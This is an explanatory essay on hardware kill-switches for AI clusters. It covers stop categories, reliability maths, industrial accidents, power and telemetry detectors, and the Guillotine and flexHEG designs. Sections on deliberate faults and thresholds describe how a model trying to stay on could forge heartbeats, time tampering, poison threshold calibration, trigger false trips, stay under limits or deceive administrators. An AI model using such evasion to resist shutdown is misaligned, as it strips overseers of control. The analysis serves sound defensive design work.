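Cutting the power immediately isn't always the best way to stop a machine. A heavy flywheel may coast for a long time without power, while a motor could have braked it in seconds. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes as follows:

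- Category 0 cuts the power to the machine's actuators immediately, and the machine stops in an uncontrolled way.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, operators may use categories 0 and 1 in dangerous situations, but not 2.

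The relay on the rack performs a category 0 stop, as do the emergency power-off buttons in data centres. A category 1 stop for an AI system would signal the host to save its work and shut down, and then cut the power. Pausing or throttling the accelerators is closest to category 2, which machine builders don't accept as an emergency stop because a motor that still has power might start moving again. That reason applies less well to AI, because leaving the power on in a paused accelerator also preserves the memory that investigators want to read.

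Schneider Electric describes a category 1 stop as one that cuts power once the machine has stopped. If a kill-switch for an AI system waited for the host to confirm that it had stopped, a host that never confirmed it would never lose power. wenglor instead describes cutting power after a time delay. If the switch's own circuit measures that delay, say 30 seconds, the cutoff doesn't depend on what the host reports, though the delay still gives a hostile agent some warning.

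Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, explains that emergency stops count as a "complementary protective measure" and not as a primary way of reducing risk. The builder of a dangerous press must first make it safer by other means, such as a guard, and can't use an emergency stop as a substitute.

### Failure on demand, and why testing matters

Engineers rate a protective device by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does nothing when something dangerous happens and it ought to act. A switch spends most of its life waiting, so a fault can sit in it unnoticed. Suppose hidden faults arise at an average rate of λ per year, and staff test the switch every T years and repair any fault they find. A fault that arises between tests lasts, on average, for half the interval. As long as faults are rare, the chance that the switch is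 broken at a random moment is therefore about

λT / 2.

If a switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year, its probability of failure on demand is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. Monthly tests would reduce this probability to about 1 in 1,200. If nobody tests the switch for ten years, it has an 18 percent chance of not working by the end of that period. An operator can therefore gain more from frequent tests than from better parts, although a full test of a kill-switch means stopping the rack.

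The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had an untested dead-man's switch on the seabed. If the rig's power, communications and hydraulic pressure all failed, the switch was supposed to open valves that would drive blades through the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could do this alone.

The US Chemical Safety Board found hidden faults in both pods. Faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained a critical battery before the accident. In the yellow pod, a valve had two coils so that it would still work if one failed, but they were wired to oppose each other, so the valve stayed shut when both were on. A flat battery had probably disabled one coil, letting the other open the valve, so the switch seems to have fired only because the two faults cancelled out.

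It still didn't seal the well, because the pipe had buckled to one side and the blades cut only part of it. Several earlier investigations had reached different conclusions about whether the switch fired that day, and CSB accepts that it can't rule them all out. The wiring faults are less open to dispute. CSB notes that neither industry guidance nor US regulations required anyone to test the dead-man system, and that the miswired parts couldn't have passed the manufacturer's acceptance tests.

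The design also mixed the two polarities. Losing the connection to the rig triggered the switch, as in an energise-to-run design, but the switch then needed battery power to act. A kill-switch for AI could have the same flaw if, for example, a lost heartbeat started a shutdown program that needed a working processor. Fail-safe polarity protects the whole path only if every part, including the actuator, moves to its stopped state when it loses power.

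### Voting between channels

Designers often duplicate the path from sensor to output and call each copy a channel. Suppose each channel fails to respond to a real demand with probability 0.01, and that the failures are independent, meaning a fault in one channel doesn't make a fault in another more likely.

If either of two channels can stop the machine, both have to fail for the switch to miss, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the machine stops only when two of three channels agree, the switch misses when at least two of them fail:

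3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The multiplier of 3 is there because three different pairs of channels could fail.

The same arithmetic applies to false trips. Suppose each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm in a given week, and that the alarm stays on until staff check the equipment at the end of the week. With either-of-two voting, a false alarm on either channel stops the machine, so adding the second channel nearly doubles the rate of false trips. With two-of-three voting, the machine stops falsely only if at least two channels raise false alarms in the same week.

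| Scheme | Missed trips, per real demand | False trips, per week |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| Both of two | about 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

Either-of-two voting would stop the machine falsely about once a year, and two-of-three voting about once in 65 years. Two-of-three looks like the obvious choice where a false trip loses a day of work on thousands of accelerators. It misses slightly more real demands than either-of-two, but it has far fewer false trips and missed demands than a single channel.

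These figures cover only the channels. If three channels all feed one relay and its contacts weld, the machine keeps running however they vote.

### When the channels share a cause of failure

The multiplication above is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from something that disables all the channels together, such as a design error or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. With either-of-two voting, these shared failures contribute 0.001 to the probability of failure, while independent failures of both channels contribute only 0.009², or about 0.00008. The total is about 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Adding channels hardly helps, because even twenty couldn't bring the probability below 0.001.

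Salem 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, had two trip breakers in series, and either could cut the power that held up the control rods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, describes how both breakers stayed closed on 22 February 1983 when the protection system signalled a trip. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. Investigators focused on why the operator had tripped the reactor and missed the breaker failure, and the plant started up again. On 25 February both breakers failed again, and this time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor.

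Each breaker had a coil that was supposed to release a latch when it lost current, a fail-safe design. The latches had jammed, which NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual trip shut down the reactor because it also sent current to a second coil, the energise-to-trip "shunt trip", which opened the breaker by a separate mechanism.

This failure is an argument for having two mechanisms that fail for different reasons. It doesn't count against fail-safe polarity, which protects against lost signals but can't free a jammed latch. The NRC later required reactors of this kind to operate the shunt trip automatically as well. It also required plants to test the two mechanisms separately, because a test that operates both at once will succeed even if one of them doesn't work.

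*Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a later report on the bulletin that NRC issued after Salem, mentions earlier cases in which one breaker of a pair had failed. Such a failure is a warning about the other breaker, which has probably had the same maintenance, but it is easy to treat as a minor repair because it does no harm when there are two breakers. In NRC's model of Salem, the first breaker path fails with probability 0.0015, and if it does, the second fails with probability 0.19, so the probability that both fail is about 0.0003. If the failures had been independent, it would have been about 2 in a million, more than 100 times lower.

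Later records suggest that a well-maintained system can be much more reliable. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* examined about 15,000 events from American reactors between 1984 and 1995. It used the component failures in a model of the whole system to estimate that the automatic trip would fail in about 2.2 of every 100,000 demands, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 5.7. Shared causes still accounted for about 95 percent of the estimated failure probability.

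The biggest contributor, at 46 percent, was the simultaneous failure of two circuit cards, one in each half of the system. The trip breakers contributed less than 10 percent, although most other estimates had identified them as the main weakness. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while it was shut down, but staff found the problem before the plant returned to power.

Counting the operators' ability to trip the reactor by hand reduced the estimate by about three-quarters, to 5.5 per million. Most of the improvement came from the manual signal bypassing the two cards. A stop button for an AI cluster would bring a similar benefit only if it had its own path to the power supply. If the button only sends a message to the monitor, a frozen monitor disables both the button and the automatic trip.

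### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) trace the accidents partly to AECL's decision to leave some of these out of the Therac-25 and rely more on software.

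The Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to deaths from the Therac-25 at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was hurt. Nobody noticed the error in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. An interlock can hide a fault as well as contain it, which is a reason to record and investigate every trip.

The machine's sensors measured the dose by detecting the electric charge that the beam produced, but the unspread beam was so intense that it overwhelmed them, and they indicated a low dose. A sensor that works normally but reads low in an extreme event could prevent an automatic trip when it is needed. Testing an AI kill-switch's sensor only in ordinary conditions is therefore not enough.

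Before the accidents, AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. The analysis explicitly excluded programming errors, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure. AECL later told two clinics that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner warn that such calculations omit factors that are hard to quantify, even when those factors matter more than everything included.

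The repairs included a separate hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. A director at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency couldn't be certain all the software faults were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. The most practical argument for a hardware switch is that it can limit the damage from errors nobody has found yet.

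Hardware backups lose much of this value if software controls them. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written about 30 years after the accidents, that software still often controlled such backups.

### Faults that somebody causes on purpose

All these calculations assume that failures are random. At Salem, the reactor's need to shut down did not cause the breakers to jam. But if an AI system is trying to stay on, it will try to defeat the switch when it needs to, and a failure probability based on random faults could be far too low.

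The 1 in 100 figure for annual testing assumes that a fault is equally likely to arise at any time between tests. An agent that knew the schedule could tamper with the sensor just after a test, which would give it almost a full year before anyone noticed. It could also wait until technicians had taken one channel out of service for repairs.

Voting is also vulnerable, because three identical channels probably run the same software, and a flaw that lets an agent falsify one reading is likely to work on all three. If the agent has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw that works on all of them, the chance of a missed trip is 20 percent, and adding more identical channels does not reduce it.

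Using different kinds of sensor, such as one for power consumption and one for network traffic, would force the agent to find several flaws. If it had an independent 20 percent chance of defeating each kind, it would have a 4 percent chance of defeating a system that shuts down when either of two sensors trips, and about a 10 percent chance of defeating one that shuts down when two of three trip. The second system is weaker because the agent can ignore the sensor it finds hardest to fool. The true figures are probably higher, because an agent that can fool one sensor is more likely to be able to fool another.

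An agent could also cause false trips deliberately to undermine the switch. With either-of-two voting, it would only have to trigger one channel to stop the machine. After a few expensive stops with no apparent cause, the operators might raise the threshold or bypass the switch.

A watchdog offers little protection if the agent controls whatever sends the heartbeats. Software on a compromised host can send one every 200 milliseconds, just as healthy software does, and a windowed watchdog would accept it because it checks only the timing, not whether the system is behaving well. Designers can make forgery harder by running the monitor on its own hardware and having it send the heartbeats.

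Fail-safe polarity is more useful against a deliberate attacker than failure probabilities based on random faults. To defeat an energise-to-trip switch, an attacker only has to cut a wire or crash the monitor. With an energise-to-run switch, either action stops the rack, so the attacker has to keep current flowing through the electromagnet or bypass the contacts, which is easy for a person on site but not for software on an isolated rack.

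## How a metric and its threshold trigger the stop

Even with a perfect relay, an automatic switch will fail if its metric has little to do with danger or its threshold is too high or too low.

### What a monitor can measure

| Metric | Where the sensor sits | How quickly it reads | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical (power, current, temperature) | On the GPU's board, around its power cable, or at the building's supply | From millions of readings a second on a cable to about one a second on the board | How hard the chip is working, and in what rhythm |
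| Computational (operations, memory traffic) | Counters in the chip, or a separate processor beside it | About once a second | How much computing has taken place |
| Network (volume, destinations) | Network card or switch | As the data passes | What leaves, and where it goes |
| Behavioural (a classifier's score) | Software that reads the model's text or internal values | Each response, or each step of the calculation | Harmful behaviour, if the classifier is right |
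| Missing heartbeat | A separate timer | Within a few missed beats | Whether a component is still working |

The easiest readings to take from outside the machine tend to measure its activity rather than the danger it poses. A GPU draws much the same power whether the model is writing a poem or a phishing email, so a power limit can't distinguish them. Network readings track danger more closely, because an attack on someone else's computer has to cross the network. Traffic to an unfamiliar destination may be a better warning than a large volume of traffic, although encryption can hide what the model is sending.

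A behavioural classifier comes closest to measuring the harm itself. Mickens and colleagues sketch several kinds for Guillotine. Some would examine only prompts and outputs. Others would follow the model's internal values through each step of a calculation and interrupt the calculation if it entered a problematic region. Ma and Forzani suggest classifying behaviour on the chip, which would keep the whole path in hardware. This depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal values mean. Neither paper gives error rates for such a classifier.

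### How accurate the built-in power sensors are

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs measure their own power draw using small resistors on the board. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found an error of about 5 percent, which is 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700 watts. NVIDIA claimed an error of 5 watts.

They also found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 sampled power during only a quarter of the running time. This is a more serious problem for a kill-switch, because the sensor could miss whatever happened in the rest. When an A100 ran the same short program four times, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

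NVIDIA added an instantaneous power reading in 2023, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). But the standard reading is still an average over one second, and *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) warns that this average can't resolve short events. External meters are more accurate, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that they need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters.

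Some supercomputers already have power sensors off the chip. On two HPE Cray systems, these sensors' readings were within 5 percent and 1 percent of the true value in the manufacturer's tests, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026). The readings are consistently higher than those from the on-chip sensors because the off-chip sensors measure power before the last voltage regulators. A monitor that compared the two to catch forged readings would have to allow for that difference, so a careful forger could avoid detection by keeping the false readings within the allowance.

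### Counting operations across many accelerators

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough proxy for its capability, so a regulator might want a switch that stops any training run above a set total. This is difficult because a large run uses thousands of accelerators, and each performs only a tiny share of the work.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, propose a way to keep a joint count. Each accelerator gets an Interlock, a separate processor through which all its incoming and outgoing data must pass. The count works as follows:

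1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The Interlock gives the accelerator a new session number, sets its count to zero, and logs the operations it performs from then on.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the Interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sessions it doesn't have to its own log. For sessions it already has, it keeps the higher count.

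Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With one running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

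A developer could still try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, saving the partly trained model, and loading it into a "new" run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor to vouch for the origin of any large amount of outside data or proof that the data is several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

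The joint total is only as accurate as the local counts. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking each count from the chip's performance counters, from the code it runs, or from an estimate based on power. The power estimate looks weak because the energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work could go undetected by a perfect power meter on an A100. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most work the chip could do in its declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. With the strictest extra checks they considered, it fell to 0.059 times that maximum.

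Counting operations is a good way to enforce a legal limit on the size of training runs. It does little to stop a trained model that misbehaves, because breaking into a server may take far less computation than a normal day of serving customers.

### Error rates for detecting training

Four studies from 2026 measured or simulated how well a monitor can tell training from other work, including inference (running a finished model). Such monitoring is meant to enforce agreements that restrict training.

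In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. Their classifier caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. It was almost as accurate with 5 seconds of data as with 30. Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent against new disguises designed by evaders who had studied an earlier version. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the regular exchanges of data between the GPUs.

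These results assume that nobody forges the readings. An operator who controls the server's software could hide a training run by replaying earlier readings that showed no training, so Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 instead of using the built-in sensors. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training is distinctive mainly because the chip periodically updates the model's weights, which causes a brief dip in power. Training was hardest to detect when it was mixed with inference and changed only a small fraction of the weights. The classifier detected this disguise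 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe and fitted a detector only to permitted work, so that it flagged anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result is impressive, but it comes from one GPU running a very small model.

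A single meter on a building's power supply might also be enough to detect training. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations where nobody tried to disguise the training, the program detected it in at least 96 percent of five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second, as NVIDIA's standard reading does, cut detection to about a third. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm too, and nobody has tried the method on a real data centre.

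None of these detectors is likely to flag an AI agent breaking into a company's servers, because the agent runs on inference, which the detectors classify as permitted. Their error rates show how well a switch could enforce a ban on secret training. Petrie and Aarne list network traffic as another source of evidence but give no error rates for it.

### Why a tiny false-alarm rate is still too high

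Suppose an operator checks 10,000 servers once a second, which makes 864 million checks a day. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the switch trips falsely 864 times a day. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 3 in a trillion for the switch to trip falsely only once a year.

The problem gets worse when real emergencies are rare. If there is one a year, a false-alarm rate of one in a million produces about 315,000 false alarms for every real one, and operators will soon stop believing the alarms. Even at a rate of 3 in a trillion, an alarm is as likely to be false as real.

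Such a low rate would also be hard to confirm. To be 95 percent confident that the fleet averages less than one false trip a year, the operator would have to run all 10,000 servers for three years without a false trip.

The measured error rates are far from this. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier judged each of 10,000 GPUs every 30 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson's experiment had one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which would mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 GPUs. That estimate rests on a single alarm, so the true number could be much lower or several times higher. The errors would probably also cluster on certain kinds of work, so some customers would have constant stops and others none.

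A single meter for the whole building does much better because it requires far fewer decisions. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's readings, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per day, or about one false alarm in three years. But if that alarm triggered a kill-switch, it would stop the whole building.

### Waiting for confirmation

The simplest remedy is a persistence rule, which trips the switch only if the alarm lasts. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, and false alarms are independent, the chance of two in a row is one in a trillion. Requiring two in a row would reduce the fleet's false trips to about one in three years, but would delay the stop by one second.

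In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. An unusual but harmless job may look suspicious for as long as it runs. If each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of continuing into the next check, requiring two in a row only halves the number of false trips. Getting below one false trip a year would take 20 alarms in a row, which would delay the stop by 19 seconds.

A rule that triggers the stop only after a long unbroken run of positive checks can easily miss a real emergency. If the sensor has a 90 percent chance of detecting an emergency at each check, 20 checks in a row will detect it only 12 percent of the time. Rules that tolerate gaps are safer. The same sensor will detect the emergency in at least three of five checks 99 percent of the time.

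Kimpson used a three-of-five rule. On permitted work, the detector flagged between 0.1 and 0.6 percent of individual windows, depending on the type of work. At one new window per second, that would be about 30 to 190 flags in 8.8 hours, yet the rule produced only one alarm. Rules from two-of-three to five-of-five also caught all 188 periods of hidden training.

The building-level method waits much longer. Each five-minute window gets a number p, the share of windows from innocent work that would look at least as suspicious. The program multiplies a running score by

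1 / (2√p)

and raises the alarm when the score passes 1,000. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the score by 0.71, so innocent work tends to bring it down. The most suspicious possible window, with p of about 0.0002, multiplies it by 35, and two of those are enough for an alarm.

The alarm therefore comes after ten minutes at the earliest, and later if the run is disguised. Against one strong disguise, the method caught 68 percent of simulated runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Against the strongest disguise, it caught 87 percent within a day. These delays are acceptable for a training run that lasts months, but an agent could send out a stolen password before even the three-second alarm.

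### Combining sensors and grading the response

An operator can also require two different sensors to agree, such as one for power and one for network traffic. This adds almost no delay, and if the sensors' false alarms are independent, their false-alarm rates multiply, as they do for two checks in a row. But the false alarms are not fully independent, because a sudden rush of legitimate customers would raise both readings. As with voting between channels, requiring agreement also causes more missed trips and lets an attacker avoid the stop by fooling just one sensor.

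Petrie and Aarne want several sources for the opposite reason, so that an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. Disagreement between sensors is then grounds for suspicion, which makes forgery easier to catch but brings back the false alarms.

A graded response makes each false alarm less disruptive, though false alarms still occur. Suppose the 10,000 servers run ten training jobs, each spread over 1,000 servers, and that stopping one server stops its whole job. If each of the 864 false trips a day stopped a server, each job would stop about every 17 minutes. If restarting takes half an hour, the jobs would hardly ever run.

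If an alarm instead slowed the job to a fifth of its speed for one minute while a slower, more accurate check ran, each job would spend about 86 minutes a day throttled and lose about 5 percent of its output. That is still a large loss, but an operator might accept it for a dangerous model. Throttling can also take effect quickly. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond on a modern GPU.

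Guillotine has a still milder step called "probation", in which the model keeps running with restricted inputs or outputs and extra logging. An operator could set a low threshold for probation, a higher one for throttling or cutting the network connection, and the highest for cutting the power. But a real attack could continue during the milder steps. For fast attacks, restricting the outputs first would probably be more useful than slowing the chip.

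### When a design leaves the detector open

Ma and Forzani's throttling design and Guillotine both leave the detector to others. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it makes their safety claims depend on how well the detector works. If a detector catches half of all attacks, a switch that works 99 percent of the time stops 49.5 percent of them. Improving the switch to 99.99 percent raises that only to just under 50 percent.

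The condition matters more for Guillotine, which includes the detector in its trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the design to be secure. The detector has to read what the model produces, so a capable model might learn to write outputs that mislead it. Guillotine makes detection easier by forcing all the model's communication through channels that the detector can inspect. Mickens and colleagues accept that the best detection method will depend on the model.

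Ma and Forzani make a more modest claim, which holds up better when the detector is poor. Because throttling is meant for uncertain alarms, operators can tolerate more false alarms from a more sensitive detector. But if the detector misses an attack, the chip keeps running at full speed.

### Setting a threshold, and staying under it

A badly set threshold can disable a switch without any sign of trouble. Kimpson's detector scored each window by how unusual it looked. To set the threshold, Kimpson recorded some permitted work and chose the score that only 5 percent of its windows exceeded. In one test, the detector had learned to recognize inference but not an idle GPU. The recordings used to set the threshold included idle periods, which scored so high that they pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The detector then missed all 188 periods of hidden training and raised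 no false alarms, so it would have appeared to the operator to be working well.

Someone could cause the same failure deliberately. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold made the detector completely miss one form of hidden training. Those 18 windows were 5 percent of the new total, enough to raise the threshold into the range of scores that training produces.

One safeguard is to run some known training and check that the alarm goes off. This test would have exposed the detector with the idle-GPU mistake, which flagged only 0.17 percent of such training. But the detector with the 18 added windows still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training and would have passed, so the test also has to include disguised training.

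A person or model that knows the threshold, even a well-set one, can try to keep the reading just below it. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, evaders with access to the classifier's inner workings escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time, until retraining the classifier on their methods restored detection.

Staying under a limit usually slows the work or requires more computing. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective one against the building-level meter needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model, at least at small scale. If a switch trips when more than a gigabyte leaves a rack in an hour, an agent could send 0.9 gigabytes every hour without tripping it, but would need about 46 days to copy a one-terabyte model. A second limit of 100 gigabytes per week would catch it after a few days.

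Evasion is much easier when the harmful act is small, because a single destructive command may never approach a limit on power or volume. Keeping the classifier secret could help, but Petrie and Aarne doubt this would work against governments. They also suggest updating the classifier periodically and running it over old logs, so that developers who cheat risk being caught later. That could deter a developer who fears punishment, but it comes too late to stop an attack.

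## Published designs and their security analysis

Three published designs are meant to ensure that machines stop after an alarm, even when somebody is trying to keep them running, and each addresses a different opponent. Guillotine would confine a model that may try to escape. FlexHEG would enforce a chip owner's promises about how the chips are used. Petrie's embedded off-switches would make stolen or smuggled chips useless. Nobody has reported building any of them in full.

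### How Guillotine separates the model from its supervisor

Mickens and colleagues assume that the attacker is the trained model itself, acting while it answers requests. It may study the machine it runs on to find a way out, or rewrite its own code to become more capable.

On an ordinary server, a program and the software that supervises it take turns on the same processors and leave traces in the same caches, which are small stores of recently used data. The program can sometimes use those traces to work out what its supervisor is doing. Guillotine avoids this by running the supervisor on separate processors with their own memory, which the model's processors have no wiring to read. The supervisor's processors also control the model's processors over private wires, so stopping the model doesn't depend on the model's processors carrying out any instruction.

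The model's processors still share some memory with the supervising processors. To use a GPU, a drive or the network, the model writes a request there and interrupts a supervising processor, which checks the request and passes it on if it looks reasonable. A flaw in the code that reads these requests could let the model take over the processors that are supposed to stop it. Mickens and colleagues therefore call for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code is free of certain kinds of error. Researchers have done this for small supervising programs such as seL4, but it took a great deal of labour. A proof about the software also doesn't rule out a mistake in the chip that runs it.

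A model could also flood a supervising processor with interrupts until the processor had no time for anything else. This might let the model cause a false trip at any time by making its supervisor miss a heartbeat, so the design limits how many interrupts get through.

### Six isolation levels and a heartbeat

Guillotine's isolation levels run from normal operation to the destruction of the site.

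| Level | What happens | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its channels under supervision | Nothing |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | A change of settings |
| Severed | The supervisor blocks every channel but leaves the model's processors on | Reopening the channels |
| Offline | All processors lose power, and the network and power cables disconnect | Reconnecting the cables |
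| Decapitation | As offline, but with damage to the cables | Replacing the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Building a new site |

The control console is an administrators' machine with its own wires to the supervising processors. It changes the isolation level when the detector raises an alarm or the administrators vote for a change. The supervising software can tighten the isolation without a vote, but can never loosen it. If that software fails one of its own internal checks, it restarts the system in offline mode, so at least some of its bugs take the system offline.

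The heartbeat runs in both directions, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving the other's signal. The console normally operates the kill-switches that disconnect the cables, so if it fails, something else must disconnect them. Relays that stay closed only while the console powers them would be enough for the offline level. The two harshest levels can't work that way, because cutting a cable or flooding a room takes energy and a deliberate command. They are energise-to-trip mechanisms, so they fail if either is missing.

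Those levels add less protection than their names suggest. The model has already stopped at the offline level, and damaging the cables only makes it harder for someone to restart it. Burning the building also destroys the copy of the model inside, but this achieves little if another copy exists elsewhere.

### Working out the vote

Any three of Guillotine's seven administrators can tighten the isolation, and any five can loosen it. Suppose a model, or somebody else, has corrupted each administrator with probability 0.1, independently of the others. To block a stop, the corrupt administrators must leave fewer than three honest ones, so there must be at least five of them:

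21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018.

That is about 1.8 times in 10,000. Five corrupt administrators could also lift a stop already in force. But it takes only three to impose a stop maliciously, and the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 2.6 percent.

Changing the number of votes needed for a stop moves the risk from one side to the other.

| Votes needed for a stop | Corrupt administrators can block a stop | Corrupt administrators can force a stop |
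|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | about 6 in a million | 15% |
| 3 of 7 | about 1.8 in 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | about 1.8 in 10,000 |

Mickens and colleagues deliberately favour stopping, and their design requires three votes for every move to a tighter level, including immolation. Three votes seems sensible for a stop that only takes the system offline, but a 2.6 percent chance that three corrupt people can burn down a data centre is hard to accept. Requiring five votes for the two destructive levels would cut that chance to 1.8 in 10,000. It would reduce safety only slightly, because three votes could still cut the power.

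The figure for blocked stops is probably too low, because a model that can deceive one administrator may be able to deceive the rest with the same story. If there is a 1 percent chance that one story convinces them all, the chance of a blocked stop is at least 1 percent, more than 50 times the figure that assumes administrators are corrupted independently.

An honest administrator who fails to answer, perhaps because they are asleep, has the same effect on a stop as one who refuses to vote for it. If each of the seven has a 50 percent chance of responding within a minute, there is a 23 percent chance that fewer than three will. Guillotine therefore depends mainly on its detector to stop a fast attack, and the vote is more useful for slower problems that the detector has missed.

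### The flexHEG Interlock

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) assume the opponent owns the chips and keeps them in its own building. The opponent might be a company that has promised a regulator, or a government that has promised other governments, not to use its accelerators for certain work. If the owner would cheat only if it expected to get away with it, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that tampering leaves visible evidence. If the owner might break the promise openly, the chip has to stop working before the tampering succeeds.

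The agreed rules run on a small computer called the Guarantee Processor. In the most robust version, this processor controls the Interlock described earlier, which can count the accelerator's operations and stop passing data to it. An accelerator with no new data or instructions soon runs out of work. The Interlock's design depends little on what happens inside the accelerator, so a third party could build it without the chip designer's secrets.

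How much the Interlock can stop depends on where it is placed. An H100 GPU moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. An Interlock beside the memory would see everything but would have to keep up with the fastest flow. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for a third party to start, because data centres can replace network cards without redesigning the accelerator.

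If Interlocks in the network cards blocked all traffic, a training run spread over many racks would stall at its next exchange of data. A model that fits in one rack could keep computing, because NVLink traffic doesn't go through the network cards, but it would lose contact with the outside world. This version of the Interlock is therefore closer to cutting off the network than to halting computation.

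The Guarantee Processors can also control which accelerators work together. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data, and each Guarantee Processor requests approval for its connections from an outside authority. The processor then encrypts its outgoing data with a random key and sends that key only to the approved recipients. The authority can prevent a large cluster from forming by refusing approval. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the encryption would take about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3 percent for NVLink and 11 percent for memory.

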